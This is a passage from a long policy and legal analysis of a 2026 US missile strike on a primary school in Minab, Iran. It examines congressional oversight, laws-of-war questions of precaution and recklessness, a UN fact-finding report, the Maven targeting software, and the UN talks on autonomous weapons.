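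Subpoenas are also slow to enforce when an administration resists. Congress can refer an official for prosecution for contempt, but the administration's own Justice Department decides whether to bring charges. Congress can also go to court. House Democrats did so after subpoenaing Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in 2019, and did not get to question him until 2021.

Withholding money can work faster. NTD's *Senators Seek to Tie Hegseth’s Travel Funding to Release of Iran School* (2026) reports that in June senators tried to make part of Hegseth's future travel budget depend on the Pentagon releasing its review of the school strike and giving Congress other overdue answers. In December 2025, Congress had used the annual defence law to hold back a quarter of his travel money until the Pentagon handed over unedited video of its strikes on boats. The amounts are trivial for the Pentagon,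 but the condition embarrasses the secretary personally. The senators' proposal was meant to get documents released and would not have changed how the military uses AI. Despite the threat, the Pentagon had not published the Minab findings by early December.

Classification protects the Pentagon less from Congress than from the public. Members do not need security clearances to see secret material, and the armed services and intelligence committees routinely receive it in closed sessions. But the Pentagon decides what to bring to those sessions and who may attend, and members normally cannot repeat what they learn there. Gillibrand's group seems to have anticipated this, since it asked for a full version for Congress and a separate one for the public. A 2009 executive order forbids officials from classifying information to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders can rarely prove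 that this was the motive.

So far the Pentagon has mostly cited the unfinished inquiry, rather than secrecy, as its reason for withholding answers. That will be harder to do in January. Smith, Jim Himes and Gregory Meeks all signed the House letter. Himes and Meeks are the senior Democrats on the intelligence and foreign affairs committees, and a committee's senior Democrat normally becomes its chair when the party takes control.

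Those committees could also obtain evidence that the military's investigator could not, because they can subpoena Palantir. The most useful request would be a small one, for the school's entry as Maven displayed it in February and a log of who opened it.

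## Whether the strike broke the laws of war

A country can break the laws of war without anyone committing a war crime. These laws, also called *international humanitarian law*, limit what armed forces may attack and how. A country whose forces violate them owes the victims redress. A war crime is a serious violation committed with criminal intent, and the person who commits it can go to prison. Diane Marie Amann and Tom Dannenbaum discussed the two matters separately in Just Security in November. *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (2026) covers humanitarian law, and *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (2026), published a day later, covers American accountability.

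Lawyers who have written about the strike mostly think it was unlawful. They are divided on whether it could be a war crime, largely because they disagree about the state of mind the crime requires.

### The rules on choosing a target

Under the rule of *distinction*, armed forces may attack only enemy fighters and military objectives. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines a military objective as something that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. Both must be true "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so a building can gain or lose this status. Shiva Amelirad, who represents Iranian teachers' associations abroad, said in Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* that the school building had once been the compound's command headquarters. As a headquarters, it would have been an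 obvious military objective in a war. By 2026 it was a primary school, and nobody has produced evidence of military use. If attackers are unsure about a school's status, they must presume that it is civilian.

*Precautions in attack* are the steps attackers must take to avoid hitting civilians by mistake. Under Article 57 of the protocol, armed forces must take "constant care" to spare civilians, and those who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian.

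A further rule, *proportionality*, forbids an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. It matters less here because a planner who believed the building was an empty military facility could have expected few civilian deaths and honestly judged the attack proportionate. Joseph Orenstein points out in *When Intelligence Fails* (Just Security, 26 March) that such a judgement would have rested on false premises. Whether the attack was lawful therefore depends mainly on how well those premises were checked.

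"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so the duty is lighter for a patrol under fire than for a staff planning the first day of a war. Bill Boothby, a retired British air force lawyer who has written books on targeting law, stresses in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* that a long military build-up had given the planners every opportunity to choose their first targets carefully. Orenstein likewise finds it difficult to reconcile the use of years-old data with the duty to do "everything feasible", because the building could not move and ordinary satellite images showed what it had become.

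The duty also applies to people far above the officer who enters the coordinates. In *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, Akshaya Kumar (2026) cites commentators who note that a senior commander can take measures beyond a junior officer's authority. A junior officer could have asked for a new picture of one building, but only someone senior could have ordered new pictures of every old target or postponed the attack until analysts had looked at them.

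### How far the rules bind the United States

The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to Additional Protocol I. A treaty's rules can still bind countries that have not joined it if those rules are also *customary law*, meaning practices that countries generally follow because they accept them as legally required. Boothby thinks the protocol's rules against attacking civilians and civilian objects bind all three countries as customary law, and that the attack on the school appears to have breached them. Orenstein considers Article 57 customary law too. Kumar, of Human Rights Watch, writes that the United States accepts the general duty to take precautions.

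The American version of that duty is looser. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual requires people using force to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones "in good faith based on the information available to them at the time". Kumar contrasts this with how countries such as Australia and France have interpreted the duty, as requiring accurate intelligence about protected places before an attack. A planner who sincerely relied on the DIA's label might meet the American standard, but under the stricter one would have had to ask how old the label was.

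Since a 2023 update, the manual has required planners to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information shows otherwise. At Minab, the information pointing to a military site was wrong and out of date, and the correct information was on the school's website. An army cannot sensibly treat information as unavailable just because its staff did not look for it. Boothby similarly writes that attackers are responsible for obtaining as much relevant information as possible before an attack.

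### Honest mistakes

Orenstein interprets the rule of distinction to require that a target actually be a military objective. On this reading, the strike violated the rule whatever anyone believed about the building. He adds that the United States recognises an exception for an attacker who reasonably and in good faith believed the target was lawful.

Some such exception is reasonable because commanders can act only on what they know. In 1948, American judges at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of one charge, the needless destruction of northern Norway, because he had honestly but wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to follow him. They judged him by the situation as it had appeared to him at the time. But Rendulic was retreating in winter and could not easily find out what the enemy was doing, while the people who approved the school as a target could have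 asked for a photograph.

Oona Hathaway, a Yale law professor and former Pentagon special counsel, has questioned how readily militaries call such events mistakes. She and the journalist Azmat Khan open *“Mistakes” in War* with the American attack on the hospital in Kunduz, which the general in charge told senators was a mistake. In Kumar's summary, they argue that these errors often come from identifiable and predictable failures in the system. Anyone who knows that a target database is full of old entries can predict that some will be wrong, even without knowing which.

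Human Rights Watch took much the same view on 12 March, the day after the inquiry's preliminary findings reached the press. Its Washington director, Sarah Yager, said in *Iran* that the findings showed a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". Amnesty International also concluded that the United States had failed to take all feasible precautions.

On 2 April more than 100 international law experts based in the United States, including Hathaway, said in a joint statement that the strike probably violated humanitarian law. They said it could also be a war crime if evidence emerged that those responsible had been reckless. The signatories included Michael Schmitt, a leading authority on targeting law who has taught at American military colleges.

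Attackers have to verify each target, and care taken over one building does not make up for a failure to check another. A defender of the campaign might reply that errors are inevitable in a war this large. The introduction to Boothby's article, on Duke University's Lawfire blog, says the United States and Israel had struck more than 15,000 targets by late March, and calls the relatively low number of civilian deaths evidence of their efforts to avoid them. That is a fair point about the campaign as a whole, if the numbers are right, but it does not show that the attackers verified this target.

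### The state of mind a war crime requires

Geoffrey Corn (2024) explains in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability* that the law almost always defines targeting crimes by what the attacker did rather than by the result. The number of deaths therefore does not determine whether the strike was a war crime. A failure to take precautions is not enough by itself either. A prosecutor would have to prove what particular people knew and intended.

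The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to attack civilian objects intentionally. Orenstein argues that this requires both intent and knowledge, so even gross negligence is not enough, and an error that began with an old database entry "falls well short". Boothby also thinks the attackers would have had to knowingly direct the strike at civilians or a civilian object.

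Kumar argues that recklessness is enough for a war crime. A person is *reckless* if they recognise a serious and unjustifiable risk and take it anyway. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that war crimes may be intentional or reckless. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the same view in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a general whose troops had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. It found that someone who "recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully". Kumar also cites the tribunal's 1998 Delalić judgment, but that case is a less useful guide to air strikes because it was about killings in a prison camp.

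These four versions of an officer approving the school as a target show what difference the standard makes.

| State of mind | What the officer did | A crime if it takes intent? | A crime if recklessness is enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable mistake | Studied recent evidence and still drew the wrong conclusion | No | No |
| Negligence | Never considered that the record might be out of date | No | No |
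| Recklessness | Knew there was a serious risk that the record was wrong and approved it unchecked | No | Yes |
| Intent | Knew the building was a school | Yes | Yes |

The law is not settled on whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (2021) challenges the widespread claim that it is enough under customary law, which Human Rights Watch had made to the American defence secretary after Kunduz. The US military normally reserves "willfully" for deliberate acts. After Kunduz it found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict but had not committed a war crime, because nobody had hit the hospital intentionally. Hathaway and Khan's proposed reforms to the law of armed conflict include legal responsibility for recklessness, which suggests that they don't consider the present law sufficient.

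In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Marta Bo argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence that an attacker intended to hit civilians or accepted the risk of doing so. This is right as a matter of evidence, since courts usually have to infer what a defendant was thinking. But she also argues that the failure at Minab was so obvious that the targeting staff could hardly deny either intending to hit civilians or accepting the risk. This goes too far, because people do overlook obvious things, especially when an official record agrees with what they expect to find.

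### What the warnings add

Orenstein, Boothby and Bo wrote in March, when the known facts suggested that nobody in the chain had realised there was a problem. Orenstein thought it would be difficult to hold commanders criminally responsible without evidence of a specific warning that the site was misclassified. In July CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence. If that is true, they knew there was a risk, and that knowledge is usually the hardest part of recklessness to prove.

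But the warnings did not mention a school, so a defence lawyer could argue that the commanders knew only that some records were old. Old records are often still correct, and there really was a naval base next door. The prosecution would have to show that the risk of hitting civilians was serious and that the commanders understood this.

Whether a commander was reckless in approving a target list may depend on whether a court considers one building or the whole list. In a hypothetical case, a commander approves 500 old entries without checking them, and each has a 1 percent chance of being a civilian site. The risk at any single building looks small, but the commander should expect the list to include about five civilian sites, and the chance of at least one is more than 99 percent. Hathaway and Khan's emphasis on predictable failures supports considering the whole list, but a prosecution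 would normally concern a particular attack.

The reason for bypassing the warnings also matters, because recklessness means taking a risk without justification. CNN's sources gave "expediency" as the reason. That would be a poor justification for hitting a fixed building on the first morning of a war whose timing the United States chose, but a better one if waiting would have let the Guard's missile unit fire on American ships. The Pentagon has not explained the commanders' reasoning.

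### What the UN mission found

On 17 September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran published the strongest official finding so far, that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. The UN Human Rights Council set up the mission in 2022 to investigate Iran's repression of protesters. Three independent jurists lead it: Sara Hossain of Bangladesh, Viviana Krsticevic of Argentina and Max du Plessis of South Africa. In the same report they accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity, so it is hard to dismiss them as sympathetic to Tehran.

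The mission interviewed 73 people for the whole report and used satellite images, videos and the work of weapons specialists. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), the mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the base, and found that missiles had hit the centre of the school directly. It concluded that a first missile struck the lower floor and, shortly afterwards, a second struck the upper floor, where children had moved.

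The mission called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence", as quoted in *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026). It decided that the United States had acted "wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness". Anzalone, writing for Antiwar.com, says the mission found that the United States had "intentionally targeted" a school building, but this wording is easy to misread. The mission found that the Americans had aimed at the building. It did not find that they knew it was a school, and thought the most likely explanation was a failure to verify the target, including reliance on outdated intelligence.

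"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a modest standard. UN investigative bodies generally use it, and the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran applied it in its earlier work on the protests. Judges at the International Criminal Court use the same words when deciding whether to issue an arrest warrant, but need proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. The mission's standard is also lower than the Pentagon inquiry's. The mission cannot bring criminal cases, as CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes, though prosecutors could use its evidence.

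The mission asked the United States in June for information and meetings but received no answer, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). Iran also left nearly three dozen requests unanswered. After the mission published its report, the State Department dismissed it as not credible but did not publish the military's own findings or otherwise explain how the school became a target. CENTCOM denied responsibility for the attack at Lamerd, where the mission also found grounds to believe a war crime had occurred.

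Even some lawyers who are critical of the United States found the mission's reasoning thin. Gabor Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, concludes that the mission "could have said more to make a convincing case". *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) also finds the mission's analysis unconvincing, although its writer has "no doubt" that the United States, Israel and Iran all committed war crimes during the conflict.

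Two parts of the finding do look open to challenge. Lawyers usually call an attack indiscriminate when, for example, troops shell a whole town without picking out military targets, but the missile at Minab was aimed precisely at one building. The term can still fit, because the protocol's definition includes any attack "not directed at a specific military objective", and the school was not one. But a defence lawyer would say that the attackers aimed at what they believed was a military objective.

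The other weakness is that the mission attributed recklessness to the United States as a whole. A country can be responsible for a violation, but recklessness is a state of mind, which only people have. To show that someone committed a crime, a prosecutor would need to identify one person who recognised the risk and went ahead, and could not combine what different people knew. The analyst who wrote the 2019 note knew about the school but did not approve the strike, and the commanders who approved it may not have known about the school.

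The mission could not have solved this problem without American records. Charlie Trumbull's *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026) argues that this body of law is badly suited to giving the quick answers people want after an attack kills civilians. A conclusion about intent usually depends on documents that the attacker controls. The Pentagon has had those documents all along, so its silence is harder to defend than the mission's uncertainty.

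### A school beside a missile base

Iran had duties as well. Article 58 of the protocol requires a government to protect civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations and to move them away from military objectives as far as is feasible. Boothby considers the school's location an apparently clear breach and wants the inquiry to examine why Iran put it there. Amnesty International (2026) agrees that Iran should not have placed a school in a building next to the compound, and has called on the Iranian authorities to move civilians away from military objectives immediately.

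"Clear breach" may be too strong for peacetime, when schools near bases are common. The Pentagon, for example, runs schools on its own bases for the children of service members. The case against Iran is stronger for the weeks before the war, when American forces were visibly gathering and the authorities could have moved lessons elsewhere. On the day of the strike, staff had begun sending children home when the missiles arrived.

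A breach by Iran would not excuse the attacker, because under Article 51 of the protocol, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties to civilians, including the duty to take precautions. Without this rule, children would lose their protection because of a decision they had no part in.

The school's location beside a base also does not fully explain its destruction. A school there is in danger from stray missiles and nearby blasts, but this one collapsed because at least one missile hit it directly. Amnesty measured about 74 metres between the school and the nearest building hit in the compound.

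### Whether software can verify a target

Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify the target. They may use software to do this, just as they may use satellites, but the software must give them a good reason to believe that the target is military.

Maven could not have verified the school by displaying the DIA's entry, because an officer who read the entry there would learn nothing new about the building. Orenstein worries that the software "laundered" the old error by making a bad record look like the result of fresh analysis. A program that compared the entry with a recent photograph and a public map would do part of the checking that the law requires. Its users would still need to know which sources it searched and how often it missed schools to judge how far to trust it when it found no school.

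Bo also argues that letting a system like Maven run on outdated data would itself violate the duty to take precautions. She writes that planners can choose which datasets such a system uses, and that it can mark old data and prompt users to check it. Her argument depends on what Maven could do in February. If it had a working check for old data and somebody failed to turn it on, she is probably right. But Maven may not have had one until after the strike, in which case the failure was assuming that it did.

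Better software can also make the legal duty more demanding. A commander might argue that comparing 1,000 targets with recent pictures was not feasible if it would take analysts three weeks, but that argument is much weaker if a program can do it in an afternoon. It would also be odd if the law excused a commander for not having time to check a target list when the commander caused the shortage of time by using Maven to make the list very long.

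However, trust in software may make individuals less likely to be convicted. If an officer sincerely believed that Maven would flag any outdated target, the officer did not recognise the risk and so seems to have been negligent rather than reckless. The belief would be a defence even if it was foolish. Bloomberg reported that some CENTCOM staff expected such a warning. This could help those staff in court, but it also strengthens the case that the military as a whole failed to take precautions.

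Commanders who had seen the warnings about old data could hardly defend themselves by saying that they had trusted the software to flag it. That defence also would not help a senior officer who knew that Maven did not check for old data and let the staff believe that it did.

Human Rights Watch says that no military should base targeting decisions solely on automated or AI-generated recommendations. Amnesty goes further, saying that humanitarian law already requires "meaningful human control" over AI. The 1977 protocol doesn't contain that phrase. The requirement can be inferred from the duty to verify targets, but governments disagree about what it means, which is one reason campaigners want new treaty rules.

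### Who answers for the strike

The analysts are the easiest people to blame. After the Belgrade embassy bombing in 1999, the CIA dismissed one mid-level officer and reprimanded six other employees. At Minab, many people handled the school's record over a decade, and at least one noticed the change and wrote it down. Orenstein suggests prosecuting for dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the American military code. A prosecutor would only have to show that someone neglected a duty they knew about or should have known about. But the code mainly covers people in uniform, so a civilian analyst at the DIA would normally face dismissal at most.

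The stronger case is against the commanders who approved the target lists, because they had the authority to delay the attack and had reportedly seen a reason to do so. They too could face a charge of dereliction. Orenstein doubts that *command responsibility*, under which a superior answers for crimes by subordinates, could apply. He says the superior must have known about the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it, but that is the Rome Statute's test for civilian superiors. Military commanders can also be liable for failing to stop crimes they should have known about. This broader test would make little difference at Minab unless a subordinate had committed a crime, and possibly none did.

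It is also unclear who would prosecute. Kumar writes that past American inquiries, from Belgrade in 1999 to the 2019 air strike at Baghuz, Syria, focused on the rules of engagement and did not investigate possible war crimes. The military code has no specific war crimes, so prosecutors have to use general offences such as murder, which fit targeting errors badly. The federal War Crimes Act also applies to civilians, but Orenstein notes that it exempts collateral damage and lawful attacks. The International Criminal Court would need Iran to accept its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council to refer the case, and the United States could veto a referral.

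In principle, the state is the easiest party to hold responsible, because a country answers for what its armed forces do, whether or not anyone can identify the officer at fault or explain what the software did. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty and the UN mission say the victims should receive reparation. Louis Perez writes in *AI, international law, and the Minab test* that the United States has acknowledged its responsibility, but not formally. It can pay compensation without a formal acknowledgement. The United States paid China $28 million for the damaged embassy, and in 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on the Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down. Iran had taken the airliner case to the International Court of Justice under a treaty that Washington has since ended, so bringing another case there would be much harder.

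The United States also has a duty to investigate. Boothby says an inquiry must be thorough and independent and exclude anyone who may be implicated, and that the government should publish its findings as far as security allows. He approved of choosing a general from outside CENTCOM. But CENTCOM's role in reviewing the findings weakens that independence, and the government has not published them.

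Palantir is the furthest from legal responsibility. As far as anyone knows, the company neither planned nor decided on the attack, so the duty to verify did not fall on it. A criminal case would probably require proof that its staff knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The families could try to sue over a defective product, but an American precedent is against them. Relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the US government and the makers of the Vincennes's Aegis combat system, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that they could not recover damages from either for an act of combat.

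The Pentagon might have a contract claim against Palantir if the company had told CENTCOM that Maven would catch outdated records and Maven could not. Nobody has reported such a promise. If the contract supports Palantir's denial of responsibility for the data, the military agreed to check the data itself when it bought the software.

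## What Peter Asaro and arms-control advocates argue

Peter Asaro attended the week-long UN talks on autonomous weapons that began in Geneva on 2 March 2026, two days after the strike. He teaches media studies at The New School in New York and is vice chair of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations campaigning for a treaty on such weapons. In 2009 he helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics. In 2012 he argued in the International Review of the Red Cross that people have a duty not to hand the decision to kill to a machine.

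### What they said about Minab

Asaro told the news agency AFP on 4 March that the United States and Israel had probably used AI to identify targets in Iran (Larson, 2026, *Apparent AI use in Iran war raises daunting questions*). He inferred this from the large number of targets and what looked like a very short planning phase. He was right about the United States, but the planning had taken much longer than it appeared.

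Asaro was more careful about the school. He said the attackers should have distinguished it from the base, but asked "who is they?", a person or a machine. He wondered how old the data was and whether there had been a "database error". He also considered that the missile might have fallen short of a well-chosen target or, more frighteningly, that a system had concluded the school was a threat. Of these explanations, later reporting has supported only the database error. Asaro had no inside information and never said that AI had picked the school.

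Other advocates were similarly cautious about this one strike. In its 12 March response to the inquiry's preliminary findings, Human Rights Watch stressed the outdated targeting data. *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, says that worries about AI-supported targeting "came to the fore" after Minab, which is a claim about the debate rather than the cause of the strike. Klare wrote in May for the Arms Control Association, an American group that publishes a magazine on weapons policy, that human error was the most likely explanation. In June, Amnesty International USA complained that there was still no information about AI's possible role in the decision.

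Advocates made firmer claims about the campaign as a whole. JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026) describes a joint statement from June, published by Amnesty International USA. The signatories said that AI tools had enabled American forces to strike nearly 2,000 targets in Iran in 48 hours, and they rejected the claim that AI makes war more precise or humane. It is hard to prove that AI enabled these strikes, because the military had listed many of the targets long before the war.

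Groups can also cite one another for claims that have little evidence behind them. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in June, says that some critics blamed targeting errors and civilian deaths in Iran on overreliance on AI. It cites Klare's article, which attributes the claim to unnamed critics and gives no example of a strike where this happened.

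### The argument about human control

The advocates' case depends more on how people work with fast software than on the Minab strike. Asaro told AFP that a program can list targets much faster than a person can. People do not get faster at examining them, so a commander with a long list must leave some targets alone, find more reviewers or approve targets that nobody has properly examined. Asaro thinks the desire to "move faster than your enemy" will tempt militaries to choose the last option.

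In military jargon, a system has a *human in the loop* if it cannot attack until a person approves. Campaigners say this protects nobody if the person cannot judge the target. The officer then applies the law to a picture of the situation that may be, in Human Rights Watch's words, "wrong in ways the interface does not disclose". The joint statement calls the result "rubber-stamping". Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, said more mildly that approval "could end up just being a mere formality" because of automation bias.

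Asaro thinks secrecy makes the problem worse. Because the systems are classified and opaque, outsiders cannot easily evaluate their output or find out what went wrong after a mistake. If a military never learns which approvals were bad, it has little reason to slow down.

The argument is weakest in assuming that review cannot keep up, because faster software can also free time for checking. Bloomberg's sources on CENTCOM and the Israeli source who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's suggestions support the advocates, but nobody has published review times for Iran. Speed also cannot explain why reviewers renewed the school's entry in peacetime.

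### What meaningful human control would have required

Campaigners want people to have *meaningful human control* over attacks rather than merely approve them. Article 36, a British disarmament group, brought the phrase into the debate in 2013. Definitions vary, but they usually require that a person knows enough about the target, its surroundings and the system to judge the attack, has time to do so, can stop the attack, and will have to answer for the result.

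The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact version of meaningful human control in 2018, with two conditions. The first is that the whole system of people and machines must respond to the facts that ought to matter to the people in charge, so the decision has to change if a target turns out to be a school. The second is that the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and recognises their own responsibility for what it does. The first condition clearly failed at Minab, where the building had become a school and the decision stayed the same. It would also have failed if the old entry had been kept on paper, so the concept is a test of targeting in general as much as of AI.

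Human Rights Watch wants this control to cover "speed and scale", so that the work stays within users' "cognitive capacities". Its recommendations do not set a minimum review time or a maximum age for images. The rules in this table illustrate what such limits could look like.

| Possible rule | Likely effect at Minab | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes of review for each target | None, unless the reviewer had a recent picture | A reviewer spends ten minutes on an old file |
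| A picture less than five years old | Shows the school's painted playground | May miss the clinic, whose walls went up in 2022 or later |
| A picture less than 90 days old | Shows the school and the walled-off clinic | Analysts run out of time and ask for exemptions |
| No approval until someone resolves every warning | Stops commanders from bypassing the warnings about old data | Staff dismiss warnings in bulk |
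| A list no longer than the staff can check | Leaves time for fixed sites such as the base | The commander decides what counts as a check |

The 90-day rule would have been practical, because satellites photographed the compound in December 2025. Ten minutes per target is also a modest requirement, since 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or a little over eight hours each for 20 reviewers. The officer who could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven could approve all 1,000 alone in twelve and a half hours.

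For this building, though, a minimum time would have mattered much less than a recent picture, which would have shown the problem within seconds.

The commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus calls for a pause and audit after grave civilian harm. These would have come too late for the school, but a pause might have prevented the second wave if someone with the authority to order it had recognised the harm in time.

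### Three objections

The simplest objection, from Albergotti's sources, is that human error put the school on the target list. Military experts told Albergotti that the target would have been removed if anyone had identified it as a school. Advocates can accept this, and Asaro himself had raised the possibility of a database error. Their best reply, made in Opinio Juris, is that AI can amplify failures it did not create.

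The advocates' answer is good in general, but it explains Minab only if Maven made this database entry more dangerous than it would have been in a spreadsheet. The best evidence that it did is the report that some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag old data. The advocates also say little about the database, which would have been just as wrong without AI.

Maven is not an autonomous weapon, and the more careful advocates do not call it one. Human Rights Watch treats decision-support systems separately from autonomous weapons. It calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until governments have rules on human control, data quality and openness about how militaries use AI.

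Other writers conflate decision-support systems with autonomous weapons. Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it* moves directly from automation bias in decision-support systems to autonomous weapons that cannot tell "a combatant and a child" apart, though nobody at Minab relied on a weapon to recognise a child.

An attack in Ukraine shows the difference. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones flew towards Zaporizhzhia beyond their operators' control, using AI trained to find fuel canisters. One miscalculated its path and killed three people running for shelter, according to *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026). Luke Moffett, who has written a book on military algorithms, calls it the first reported case of lethal autonomous weapons used against civilians. Nobody could call those drones off once they were out of contact, whereas people could have removed the Minab school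 from the list at any time in the years before the launch.

Campaigners have the most trouble with the objection that better software might have saved the school. Asaro says the "sales pitch" for military AI is that it makes fewer mistakes than people, a claim he says outsiders cannot check. Human Rights Watch argues that militaries are deploying AI faster than they can test it, and that even good tests show only part of how a system will behave in war. It objects to testing AI on the battlefield.

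These are strong reasons to distrust a vendor's general claims about accuracy. They are weaker reasons to distrust a program that only compares a target's label with public maps and recent photographs, because CENTCOM could test such a program safely before relying on it.

It isn't clear whether the proposed moratorium would allow a program that checks targets for schools. If a commander cancels a strike because the program found a school at the target, AI has only prevented an attack, and campaigners would presumably be glad. But if an officer approves a target because the program found no school, AI is part of the basis for the attack. A moratorium would be easier to defend if it covered AI that proposes targets but not AI that checks them, provided that a finding of no school never replaced a person's check.

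### Whether the proposed treaty would cover Maven

The treaty that campaigners have sought for over a decade would probably not have applied to the strike, because Maven does not engage targets. Human Rights Watch defines autonomous weapons systems as those that "both select and engage targets without human intervention". Drafts that the UN's expert group discussed in 2024 and 2025 similarly covered only systems that engage a target as well as identify or select it.

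Campaigners could respond that approving a target without examining it should not count as human intervention. Human Rights Watch comes close to this when it asks governments to ensure that life-and-death decisions are not "de facto automated". If negotiators included that principle in the definition, the treaty might cover a system like Lavender when its users merely confirmed what it proposed. Under the narrower definition, a military could stay outside the treaty's scope by requiring someone to press a button.

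Some of the draft text would suit Minab well if it applied to decision-support software. In *Box V* (2026), a statement made in Geneva on the day of Asaro's interview, Stop Killer Robots welcomed a paragraph saying that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines. In *Box IV* (2026), another statement made that day, the campaign asked the group to delete "in addition to their legal obligations" from a different part of the draft, because it wanted the requirements there to become obligations themselves.

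The campaign has linked the two subjects in other ways. In August, a Stop Killer Robots (2026) paper arguing for treaty negotiations cited press reports on Lavender and on the American use of AI in Iran. The campaign's director, Nicole van Rooijen, spoke in November of "autonomous weapons technology, including AI in the targeting cycle". That phrase would cover Maven, but it is broader than the definitions in the drafts.

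Governments discuss software of this kind in a separate forum. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly called for informal exchanges on military AI, which took place in Geneva over three days in June. The meeting was meant to help countries decide what the General Assembly should do next, and it could not adopt rules. The United States did not attend. The Arms Control Association (2026) reports that experts at the meeting described how militaries use AI, and it gives Maven's role in Iran as an example. The association calls Maven an "automatic targeting system" and lists decision-support systems as another category, so specialists do not agree on what to call it.

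### Where the talks stood in late 2026

The autonomous weapons talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, the convention's expert group had a mandate to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the experts could discuss what the rules might say without agreeing that they would be binding.

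On 1 September Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the group that its draft, a mix of prohibitions and regulations, was a valuable framework (Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026)). Three days later, diplomats doubted that the group would agree on anything, because the United States and Russia opposed the text (Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026)). The group eventually adopted a much weaker report.

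At the November review conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the member states start negotiating rules. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favor of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how negotiators weakened the proposal, which began as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. By Friday night the text referred to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, negotiators tried a version that dropped the promise of a binding treaty but still mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". An hour and a half later negotiators had removed both, and the countries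 agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account is consistent with the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), which says the work is to finish by 2028.

Løvold blames both powers in his headline, though in his account Russia made the last objections. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the United States had also opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome "a significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said people could see the glass as half full or half empty.

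Minab seems to have played little part in these negotiations. Asaro discussed it with a journalist on the sidelines in March, but neither the Associated Press nor Løvold mentions the school in reporting on the November talks. A delegation may have raised it in a closed session. It would have been an awkward example for supporters of the treaty, because their proposed rules would not have covered the software.

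Løvold thinks that governments serious about binding rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere. After similar frustrations with the same convention, groups of countries wrote separate treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined either one. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way would probably not bind the United States, and it would cover a strike like the one on Minab only if it defined those weapons more broadly than the drafts do.
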